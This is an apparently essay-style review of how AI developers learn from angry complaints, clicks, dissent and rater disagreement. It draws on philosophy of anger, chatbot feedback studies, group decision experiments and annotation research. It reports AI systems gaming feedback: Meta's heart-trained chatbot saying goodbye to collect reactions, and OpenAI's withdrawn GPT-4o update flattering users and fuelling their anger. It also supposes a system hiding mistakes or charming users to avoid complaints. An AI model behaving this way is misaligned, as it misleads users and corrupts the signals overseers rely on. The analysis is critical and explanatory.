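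Srinivasan sets out several conditions for apt anger. There must have been a real moral violation, and the angry person must know about it. The violation must also be what makes them angry. Someone who knows that a friend lied to them, but who gets angry at everything that friend does, fails this condition. The anger must also be in proportion to the violation, which rules out someone who stays furious for life because a friend lied about liking their cooking.

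These conditions help with the short-tempered user from the earlier example, whose shouts followed a real wrong only 23% of the time. That figure is a sensible estimate before anyone has looked at the conversation, but somebody has to look at what happened to find out which shouts belong to the 23%. Srinivasan objects to people who dismiss a woman's anger by calling her shrill, because they attribute the anger to her character and never ask whether she has a reason for it. A developer who deletes a complaint because the user is always complaining does much the same.

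Srinivasan argues that apt anger also has a value of its own, which she compares to the value of appreciating something beautiful. Someone could have all the right beliefs about injustice and always act on them, but feel nothing. Such a person has done nothing wrong, but Srinivasan thinks they are missing something.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagrees that anger can be apt in this way, because she thinks it includes a wish for payback. Either the angry person believes that making the offender suffer will undo the harm, which is false, or they want to lower the offender's status, which is morally suspect. Nussbaum makes an exception for "transitional anger", which quickly turns into an effort to improve the future. Srinivasan replies that we often want recognition instead of revenge. If a friend betrays you, you may want her to understand the pain she caused, and it would be no comfort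 if she broke her leg.

Nussbaum also has a practical case against anger, which Lepoutre summarises in *Rage Inside the Machine*. She argues that the wish for payback wastes energy, because payback seldom undoes the wrong. She also argues that angry speech makes its targets anxious and defensive, which destroys the trust people need to cooperate, and that it can start a cycle of revenge. Pettigrove adds that anger can blind people and interfere with communication, and recommends meekness instead.

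Lepoutre replies that angry speech can draw hearers' attention to features of a situation they would otherwise overlook, and can help them notice an injustice for which they don't yet have a concept. This matters most in divided societies, where one group's injuries are often invisible to another. Lepoutre's main examples are the abolitionist Frederick Douglass and Malcolm X, who were angrier than Nussbaum's exception allows. Lepoutre limits the claim to skilful angry speech and leaves social scientists to determine when its benefits outweigh its harms.

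If Lepoutre is right, angry feedback may be most useful where a developer's categories are poor. A form that asks users to rate an answer for accuracy and politeness has no place for the complaint that the answer was accurate and polite but condescending. The developer may first learn that condescension matters from an angry paragraph.

### The cost of staying calm

Srinivasan thinks Buckley's advice, even if it had been prudent, would have left Baldwin with an unfair choice. He could respond to injustice as it deserved and suffer for it, or suppress a justified response to protect himself. She calls having to make this choice affective injustice. It adds to the original wrong and falls hardest on people whom others already regard as hysterical or aggressive.

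Srinivasan doubts that most people can feel angry and still behave calmly, because for many of us a raised voice is part of being angry. People can learn to do it, as members of nonviolent movements have, but the training is long and difficult. A critic might allow people to feel angry but count only their calm complaints, and that rule is easier for some people to follow than for others.

In 2022 the philosopher Tyler Paytas argued that aptness isn't enough to justify anger. Paytas holds that we can recognise and condemn a wrong in other ways, with the same benefits but without the same harm. Paytas also argues that anger involves attitudes and urges to act as well as a judgment, so showing that the judgment is accurate doesn't justify the rest. Srinivasan could answer that knowing about an injustice can't replace feeling it, just as knowing that a painting is beautiful can't replace seeing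 its beauty. They disagree, then, about whether anything other than anger can let us appreciate an injustice in this way.

A value learner doesn't need to settle that dispute. Even if Paytas is right that people should give up anger, the judgment in an angry message may be accurate, and a developer can use that judgment without approving of the emotion. Paytas's distinction helps here because it separates the claim that a wrong occurred from the urge that comes with it.

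Affective injustice has proved hard to define. Srinivasan considers a victim of racism whose blood pressure would rise dangerously if he got angry. She is inclined to count this as affective injustice, but is open to reserving the term for cases where anger would leave the victim worse off because other people react to it unjustly. In 2022, Francisco Gallegos objected that philosophers had identified particular kinds of affective injustice without making the general idea clear, and proposed that people suffer affective injustice when they lack emotional goods they are owed. That definition covers far more than anger, but to apply it we first have to decide what people are owed.

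Srinivasan still defends the original argument, but she emphasises its limits more in an interview that shares her paper's title, *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2025). She says anger is most often counterproductive when there is no organised movement to direct it. Some anger isn't apt at all, and some responds to a real problem but blames the wrong people. Lepoutre gives the example of a car worker who directs his anger at immigrants after his employer unfairly dismisses him for reasons unconnected with immigration.

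### What an angry complaint leaves open

Suppose two tenants write to their landlord about a lift that has been broken for a month. A lawyer on the second floor sends a furious letter. A wheelchair user on the sixth floor, who has learned not to expect much from landlords, sends two polite lines.

The lawyer's letter is good evidence that she thinks the landlord has crossed a boundary of hers. She expects him to keep the building in working order and believes he has put his own convenience first. He might not have known this if she had only ticked a box marked "dissatisfied".

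Her letter doesn't show that she is entitled to what she expects. Lepoutre imagines a white supremacist who is enraged that a black family has moved into the neighbourhood. His anger reveals a boundary as clearly as the lawyer's, but the family has wronged nobody.

The letter also doesn't show how high a priority the lift should be in the landlord's budget. If he ranked repairs by how angry the tenants were, he would put the lawyer's needs above those of someone who can't leave her flat. He would do better to ask both of them what they can't do while the lift is broken, and what they would give up to have it working sooner.

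The landlord also can't tell the right remedy from the lawyer's anger alone. She may want the lift repaired, an apology, a lower rent or some sign that he takes her seriously. If he has a good explanation, such as having spent the repair money on a boiler that had started to leak gas, he can learn something by giving it. In the experiments, people's anger fell when they learned that the offender had a strong reason, so if the lawyer calms down, she was probably objecting mainly to neglect. The wheelchair user may accept the explanation just as readily, but she still won't be able to get downstairs.

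## What happens when systems learn from frustrated users?

The developer of a popular chatbot has too many users to reply to each one, so it learns mostly from what they type and click. Most open anger at AI systems appears in real use, because users have their own tasks to finish and may lose an afternoon to a bad answer. Paid raters have less reason to get angry because they are comparing answers to somebody else's question.

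### Complaints in conversation

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two collections of real conversations. In LMSYS, people were comparing chatbots. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and mostly used the models for everyday tasks.

The researchers counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, explained how to correct it, or asked for something missing. For example, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counted. This definition covers far more than anger, which they didn't measure separately.

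Researchers labelled user feedback in 109 conversations by hand, then asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to do the same. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. When it only had to decide whether a message was feedback, it was right 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. People can do this task fairly reliably. Two of the researchers scored 0.70 on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

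The team then used the software on a larger sample to look for causes of complaints. Refusals explained little, since they made up less than 3% of the chatbots' responses and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. The requests that led to complaints were slightly more toxic and slightly lower in quality than average in LMSYS, but not in WildChat. Liu and colleagues concluded that most complaints come from unsatisfying answers. This is plausible but not firm, because they reached it by elimination and used a detector that missed most feedback.

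Praise looked less trustworthy than complaints. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised the model for answering something it should have refused. Some LMSYS users praised it to coax it into going further. A developer who discarded complaints as hostile and kept praise as friendly could end up rewarding the worse behaviour.

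### Why an accurate complaint can be a poor lesson

Liu and colleagues next tested whether complaints could improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' requests and trained the small models on those. In one version, GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint and wrote an answer that addressed it, while in others it saw only the original request. Another version used no new answers and trained the models to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely.

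The researchers used two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by people for the purpose, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both. These are the results for training on WildChat:

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
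| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints, ignoring the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it did worse than ignoring the complaint and left Vicuna below its starting point. With LMSYS data, using the complaint again lowered both models' WildBench scores and helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench.

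One reason may be that a complaint contains information the model didn't have when it answered. If someone asks for a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis, training pairs the first message with an answer to both. The model learns to guess at unstated wishes, which the next user may not have. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar about WildBench, where requests are already clear and detailed. A model that has learned to look for unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely. They also consider a simpler explanation, that this training helps only with easier tasks. The experiment doesn't settle which is right.

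Another of their tests fits the first explanation. A reward model compared answers written with and without knowledge of the complaint. Given only the original request, it preferred the answer written with that knowledge in 19% of comparisons. This rose to 48% when the model was also given the complaint, so that answer still had no advantage.

A dataset built from complaints also leaves out everyone who was content. Suppose 100 people ask for a summary, 10 say it is too short, and the other 90 read it and leave. The dataset then contains 10 requests for longer summaries and none for shorter ones. All 10 may have described exactly what they wanted, but training on their messages could make the summaries worse for the other 90. Each complaint is still useful within its own conversation, where the system can write a longer summary.

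### Learning from hearts

Clicks are easier to collect than complaints but carry less information. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can leave on answers from Meta's chatbot. About one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The team chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week. Thumbs-down reactions predicted that people would leave, but the team didn't train on them.

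One reward model was trained on 1 million examples to predict which answers users would mark with a heart. The share of examples with hearts was increased to 10%. Every answer without a heart counted as a zero, so the data didn't distinguish furious users from satisfied or bored ones who didn't click.

The researchers combined this reward model with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a different weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

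| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The last row shows how the model got some of them. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to have one in the training data, and the model learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight answered gibberish with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

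The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely like being refused. Removing unsafe examples from the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety model to correct the bias. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, but it predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

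### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Other changes involved memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks.

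Before the release, a small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' ratings. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings were probably good evidence of what people enjoyed in the moment, but OpenAI had used them to decide whether the model was good for people.

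A system that learns to avoid making its users angry may learn to feed their anger at other people. If Maya told such a system about the colleague who took her slides, it could earn a thumbs-up by agreeing that he was a thief and encouraging her to say so in front of the team.

### What a system learns by avoiding complaints

Users complain about a mistake only if they notice it and bother to say so. Suppose 10 answers in 100 contain a serious mistake, and users notice half of these and complain about 40% of those they notice. The developer will receive 2 complaints per 100 answers.

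Halving the number of mistakes would cut this to 1. So would making mistakes half as easy to notice, perhaps by sounding more confident, or making users half as willing to complain, perhaps by being charming. A reward that counts only complaints would be the same for all three changes. Neither Meta nor OpenAI reported that its model had learned to hide mistakes. But Meta's model learned to collect hearts while its helpfulness score fell, so a system can improve its ratings without improving its answers.

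Users also complain about correct answers. Someone who has spent their savings on a café may give a thumbs-down to an accurate warning that it will lose money and a thumbs-up to a compliment about the menu. A count of complaints is therefore weak evidence of answer quality until someone reviews a sample of the answers, including ones that nobody complained about.

### Facebook's angry face

Facebook made a different mistake by counting anger as approval. In 2018 it began ranking posts by how much "meaningful" interaction they produced. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a points system in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. An angry face therefore counted five times as much as a like, even if the person clicking it wanted to see less of that kind of post.

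Publishers and politicians adapted to Facebook's new algorithm. The head of BuzzFeed told Facebook that one of its most successful posts, a list about white people, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led the party to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half. The points for comments and shares probably contributed to this, along with the angry face.

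In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Earlier attempts to demote bad posts had sometimes failed because the posts' scores were so high, close to a billion, that halving them made little difference.

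The improvement shows that Facebook had been using anger badly, but negative reactions can still be useful. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes an internal Facebook analysis of milder signals, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. When Facebook used these to predict what people would dislike, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. However, people use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

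The X is also easier to interpret than the angry face. Someone who closes a post probably doesn't want it, but someone who leaves an angry face on a report about a factory poisoning a river may be angry at the factory and grateful for the report. If Facebook counted the angry face as dislike, it would hide the report, and if it counted it as approval, it would also promote posts designed to enrage people. Giving the angry face a weight of zero avoids both errors but ignores every reader who used it to object to a post.

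People may also have adapted their posts to the new weights. Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, compared reactions to anti-vaccine posts with forecasts from before Facebook began removing them. The share of angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions was 26% lower than forecast on pages and 40% lower in groups, while reactions that Facebook reportedly favoured, such as love and sadness, became more common. The researchers suggest that anti-vaccine groups had begun framing posts to suit the algorithm. But they studied the removals, not the weights, and Facebook may simply have removed the posts that drew the most anger.

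### Frustration that goes unheard

A developer can't weigh anger that the system fails to detect. Many voice assistants turn speech into text before a language model processes it, which discards the user's tone. Newer models process audio directly. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested whether eight of them could recognise a frustrated user.

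They made four recordings of each of 353 tasks, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice. They then asked the models to ignore the words and label the tone. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices as frustrated. But when actors performed strong anger, seven of the eight models recognised it in 73–100% of recordings.

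The frustration in the synthetic voices was mild, and people also found it hard to hear. Ten listeners judged short excerpts correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight models did better than chance on the same excerpts.

Frustrated wording had a much larger effect than tone. The models labelled 40–75% of recordings with frustrated wording and a neutral voice as frustrated, even though they were instructed to ignore the words. Tone made a noticeable difference only when the wording was also frustrated, and only in some models. In the clearest case, a frustrated tone raised the share labelled as frustrated by about six percentage points.

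Some information about tone does reach the models. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of two models to pick out the frustrated recording from each pair. With states from an early stage of processing, it was right 67% of the time for one model and 69% for the other. With states from the point where the models produced an answer, its accuracy was 61% and 54%.

Seven models answered just as accurately when the user's voice sounded frustrated, but they had not recognised the frustration. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that the result is no evidence of how the models would treat frustration they did recognise. The frustrated wording is better evidence, because the models recognised it and still answered about as accurately.

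The study used English speech and single requests, and didn't train any model on the results, so it can't show how much real frustration is missing from feedback. But a developer who used these models to search voice recordings for unhappy users would mostly find those who put their frustration into words. Someone who asked politely for the third time, in a clearly frustrated tone, would probably count as satisfied.

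## Does dissent help groups judge better?

So far we have treated feedback mainly as evidence about the person who gives it, but dissent can also affect the people who hear it. Psychologists have tested whether groups make better decisions when somebody disagrees, even if that person is wrong. If groups do, developers might have a reason to keep dissenting labels that doesn't depend on what the dissenter values.

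### Choosing a pilot

The best evidence comes from a puzzle called a hidden profile. Everyone in a group has some of the same facts, and each member also has facts that nobody else has. The shared facts make a poor option look best, so the group can find the right one only if its members tell each other what they know. Groups are bad at this. In the first such experiment, published by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when each member had just some of them.

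*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used the puzzle to test the effects of dissent. Groups of three students had to choose a long-haul pilot for an airline from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as an ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all.

| | Candidate C | Each of candidates A, B and D |
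|---|---|---|
| All ten attributes | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| The six attributes each member saw | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

A, B and D each had four strengths and six weaknesses. All three members saw the four strengths, but each saw a different two of the six weaknesses. For C, everyone saw all three weaknesses and one strength, and each member saw two of the other six strengths. When the researchers tested the material on other students, 87% of those who saw every attribute chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one member's share.

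Participants memorised their facts, named their favourite candidate and handed back the information. The researchers then formed groups according to these first choices. They told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and that every member knew things the others didn't, then asked for a unanimous decision.

| | All favoured the same wrong candidate | Disagreed, but nobody favoured C | Disagreed, and one member favoured C |
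|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 28 | 46 | 42 |
| Groups that chose C | 7% | 26% | 62% |
| Average length of discussion | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Share of all facts mentioned | 54% | 71% | 71% |
| Share of facts about C mentioned | 46% | 58% | 77% |

Groups that agreed at the start had little reason to go through the evidence. One of them exchanged no facts, and just compared preferences and picked the candidate everyone liked. Groups that disagreed had to argue about their favourites, and so brought up more facts about C. Statistically, the amount they said about C accounted for their better results. A member who favoured C helped more directly, by keeping that candidate under discussion. Whether one person disagreed with two others or all three wanted different candidates made no difference to the results.

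The benefit of having a dissenter who favoured C is fairly well supported. The evidence that mistaken dissent helps is weaker, because it rests on 12 successes in 46 groups with mistaken dissent, compared with 2 in 28 groups that agreed. One more success among the groups that agreed would have made the difference statistically insignificant by the usual threshold. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign who favoured C, so those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

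Other experiments have had mixed results. Stasser and Titus also tried to create disagreement in some of their groups by giving members different facts, and these groups did no better than the others. But a later analysis found that at most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences. In a 2002 study by several members of the 2006 team, groups with a lone dissenter chose the best option only 5% of the time. That option had a smaller advantage over the others, so groups may have needed to pool more facts to recognise it.

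### Dissenters and devil's advocates

If disagreement helps by making people examine the evidence, a group that agrees might get the same benefit by asking someone to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this and describes the results in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In an experiment that began in 1998, four people sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favoured a low figure. The messages they saw from the others were scripted, and in some groups one person appeared to argue for a much higher figure. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were the same.

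People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) used a management problem to compare a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. People suggested more and better solutions after hearing the sincere dissenter than after hearing any of the devil's advocates, including the one known to agree with the assigned position.

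Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they can't change that person's mind. The "sincere" dissenter in the second experiment was in fact an accomplice typing from a script. The participants didn't know this, so the benefit came from believing that somebody really disagreed with them.

These experiments measured people's thoughts and suggestions, not whether a group reached the right decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more creative solutions aren't necessarily better. They also cite reviews that found that techniques such as devil's advocacy improve group decisions. An assigned critic may therefore be better than no critic, though less useful than a sincere one.

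To benefit from dissent, a group also has to let it influence what the group does. In a 2001 study of teams at work, De Dreu and West found that minority dissent went with more innovation only where members took part in decisions. A team that lets people object but leaves every decision to its manager may get little from their objections. This evidence is weaker than experimental evidence because the study relied on people's ratings of what had happened in their teams. Someone who believes that good teams argue may remember more arguments in a successful team.

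### Why arguments at work look less helpful

Participants in these experiments did not have to keep working with the dissenter afterwards. Researchers usually study disagreement in longer-lasting teams by asking members how much conflict they experience and comparing the answers with the team's performance. They distinguish task conflict, or disagreement about the work itself, from relationship conflict, or personal friction. More recent studies also cover process conflict, about how to organise the work, and status conflict, about rank within the team.

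Three large reviews have combined such studies, and their results for task conflict differ. *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) found that teams with more task conflict performed worse, with an average correlation of −0.23, although textbooks had taught that it helps teams. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) used far more data and found almost no relationship, with a correlation of −0.01. The latest review, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun), covers 268 samples of teams and finds a small negative correlation.

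| Type of conflict | Samples | Average correlation with performance | Range containing 80% of correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 211 | −0.09 | −0.48 to 0.30 |
| Relationship | 204 | −0.28 | −0.61 to 0.05 |
| Process | 40 | −0.33 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Status | 15 | −0.38 | −0.61 to −0.15 |

With a correlation of −0.09, differences in task conflict would account for less than 1% of the variation in performance, compared with about 14% for status conflict. But the last column shows that the correlation for task conflict varies widely between settings. If the correlations follow a bell curve, task conflict goes with better performance in about 38% of settings, while relationship conflict does so in only about 14%.

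The results vary partly because researchers measure performance differently. When they measured how well teams met their goals, the average correlation with task conflict was −0.21. It was close to zero for innovation and 0.19 for the quality of decisions. The last figure is the most relevant to the pilot experiment, but it comes from only eight samples, and the true average could plausibly lie between −0.29 and 0.67. De Wit and colleagues had also found more favourable results for decision quality and for top management teams, but Yuan and colleagues found no clear difference for such teams.

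In all three reviews, task conflict looked worse where it was closely tied to relationship conflict. People may take criticism of their plan as a personal attack, or criticise a plan because they dislike the person who proposed it. Either way, a team arguing about a budget may soon be arguing about who is selfish.

The wording of the questionnaire may matter for the same reason. Studies that asked about debates and discussions found correlations with performance that were, on average, 0.29 more favourable than those in studies that asked about conflicts and disagreements. Much of this gap disappeared once Yuan and colleagues controlled for other differences between the studies, so it may not be due to the wording alone.

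Culture and the kind of work may also matter. Task conflict was less negatively related to performance in more individualistic countries. Yuan and colleagues found the most negative relationship in production and service work, where teams depend on routine coordination. De Dreu and Weingart had found that conflict did more damage in complex work than in production, so it is unclear from these reviews which jobs benefit from argument.

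None of these correlations proves that conflict makes teams perform better or worse. A team may start arguing because it is missing deadlines, and a bad manager can cause both arguments and poor work. The way researchers collect the data can also exaggerate the link. The correlation with task conflict was more negative when members rated their own team's performance, perhaps because unhappy people give low marks to everything. In studies that measured performance later than conflict, the average correlation for task conflict was about −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

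Surveys and experiments also measure different things. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues controlled whether people began with different opinions, while the surveys asked how much conflict people had experienced. A team that settles a difference of opinion over lunch may not think of it as conflict. So the pilot experiment's finding that differences of opinion help can be true even if teams that report a lot of conflict tend to do slightly worse.

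*The dynamic nature of conflict* (Jehn and Mannix, 2001) followed teams over time and found that the best teams had moderate task conflict halfway through their work and little relationship conflict. Their members trusted and respected one another, discussed conflict openly and had similar values from the start. The students choosing a pilot also shared the goal of picking the best candidate. Most of this research is therefore about people who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it, and it offers much less guidance about people who want different things from an AI system.

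### What a label leaves out

Raters who label data independently don't have the discussion that helped the students. In another part of the pilot study, 83 students each saw one member's share of the facts and chose a candidate without talking to anyone. Their answers resemble an ordinary set of labels: 27 chose B, 26 chose D, 21 chose A and only 9 chose C.

If the group had voted, it would have hired B. More voters with the same kind of information wouldn't have helped, because they would have seen the same strengths in the wrong candidates. As *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) explains, majority voting assumes that all raters are equally reliable and make random errors. A hidden profile violates the second assumption because it pushes everyone towards the same kind of mistake.

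Keeping all 83 labels would have preserved the nine votes for C, but the labels don't show that those nine were right. In the main experiment, about a quarter of the groups in the second column chose C even though none of their members had favoured it beforehand, so a vote on their first choices could not have produced that result.

A mistaken dissenter in a conversation might lead someone to check a fact, but in a dataset the same mistake only lowers the correct answer's score relative to the wrong one. Suppose ten raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and one of them picks the wrong one. The score gap that best fits these labels is ln(9/1), or 2.2. If a second rater makes the same mistake, the gap shrinks to ln(8/2), or 1.4.

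*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should release each rater's preferences instead of a combined label, partly so that researchers can study why people disagreed. This is a good reason to keep the records, but they only help if somebody investigates them. By then the raters may be unavailable, and a label doesn't record which facts they noticed or what would have changed their minds.

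*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a preliminary test with two experts, who labelled a set of texts separately and then agreed on final labels by discussing them. The researchers gave language models the experts' original labels and had them simulate the discussion. The models recovered only about half of the judgments that the experts had reached together. Better models might do better, but the result suggests that the final judgments depended on more than the original labels.

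### Getting raters to answer one another

Some projects already build discussion into labelling. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), human raters often settle disagreements about ambiguous cases by discussing them. In *Judgment Sieve*, researchers put online workers who had disagreed about an item into groups of two or three, and asked them to discuss it in a live chat and write a guideline for future raters. These discussions produced five new guidelines for judging whether comments were toxic and six for whether words had similar meanings. Through these guidelines, a disagreement between two or three people could affect how many others understood the task.

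Another approach is to resolve confusion before the main work begins. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used a trial round of about 50 items to answer labellers' questions and revise the instructions. Five raters then labelled each item independently. The paper argues that the remaining disagreement didn't come from unclear instructions, because all five raters chose different labels for only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence that the instructions were clear, since five people picking at random from five options would all differ only about 4% of the time. Asking the raters why they still disagreed would be a better test.

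Discussing every disagreement would be expensive. In MultiPref, the dataset described earlier, raters diverged on about 3,900 pairs. If three people spent five minutes discussing each pair, the discussions would take about 975 hours of paid time. A developer could instead have raters discuss a sample of each common type of dispute and write guidelines for the rest.

The evidence suggests that raters should first judge each item alone, so that they don't adopt the view of whoever speaks first. Those who disagree should then discuss their reasons and the facts behind them, with either a person or an AI system running the discussion, and judge the item again. The developer should keep both sets of labels and the reasons, because changing one's mind after hearing a new fact is different from giving in to pressure.

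This procedure should help most when someone has overlooked something. If one rater knows that a medical answer recommends a dangerous dose, the others can check it and change their labels. Discussion can also reveal that two people have understood a request differently. The groups choosing a pilot had to decide unanimously, but developers shouldn't copy that rule for disputes about values. Two flatmates who want different temperatures may discover that one of them is ill, or that a cheaper tariff would let them afford more heating. If they still disagree, no further fact will show which temperature is correct, and requiring unanimity would only hide the disagreement.

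## What changes in a model when minority judgments are dropped or outvoted?

Few projects have raters discuss their disagreements. Most developers train on existing labels, and either reduce each split vote to a single label or drop it. To measure how this changes a model, researchers have to train several models that differ only in how split votes were handled in training, then compare what the models write.

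### Who rates, and how developers combine the ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied both questions with one set of ratings. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (recognising and considering the user's feelings).

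The answers came from a language model with no safety filtering. Their quality varied widely because the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as an empathetic person and sometimes as someone who believes in patriarchy. One prompt asked why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid, and the model agreed that they are and blamed their upbringing.

About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. This includes mild differences, such as between "agree" and "strongly agree". The team had already removed about a quarter of its recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving the same rating on every dimension. Unlike many of the filters described earlier, these checks don't test whether someone agrees with other people.

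Some groups rated the same material differently. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man's chance would be about 45%. If a white rater had a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a Black rater's chance would be 59%. If a liberal rater had a 50% chance of calling it emotionally aware, a conservative's chance would be 56%. Ali and colleagues say men rated answers "18% less toxic", but that figure is a change in odds, which sounds larger than the change in probability.

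People also disagreed a great deal with members of their own group. Chance-corrected agreement on toxicity ratings was only between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group the team examined. Women agreed with one another no more than men did. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns from many different opinions whose average differs slightly from men's.

The team tested whether the choice of raters affects a model by using DPO to train seven small open models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' ratings did so 4.6 points more often than those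 trained on Black raters' ratings.

These results show that a model changes with its raters, but not that one group's ratings are better. Black raters were more likely than white raters to call an answer emotionally aware, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower emotional-awareness scores to the models trained on their ratings. It may simply score emotional awareness more like the white raters did. Two experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 85% of them, but the team didn't ask each group to judge the model trained on its own ratings.

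For the second question, the team kept the same raters but changed how it combined their toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each version reduced toxicity compared with the original models.

| What the team did with the ratings of each answer | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them and rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Used the most common rating, breaking ties at random | −0.158 |
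| Used one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept the answer only if all its raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, a difference of 0.084. That difference is more than twice the one between models trained on women's ratings and models trained on men's. They conclude that disagreement contains a safety signal that voting suppresses.

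The second row makes that explanation doubtful. If three people rate an answer 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if all three had chosen 3. Averaging hides disagreement, yet it worked about as well as keeping every rating. Averaging does let every rating influence the result, while the majority vote in this study often didn't. Two raters who disagree always produce a tie, and three raters with five options often do, so the "majority" rating was frequently a random choice. This may be why voting did little better than using one person's rating. The experiment is good evidence against discarding ratings, but it doesn't show that minority views in particular made the models safer.

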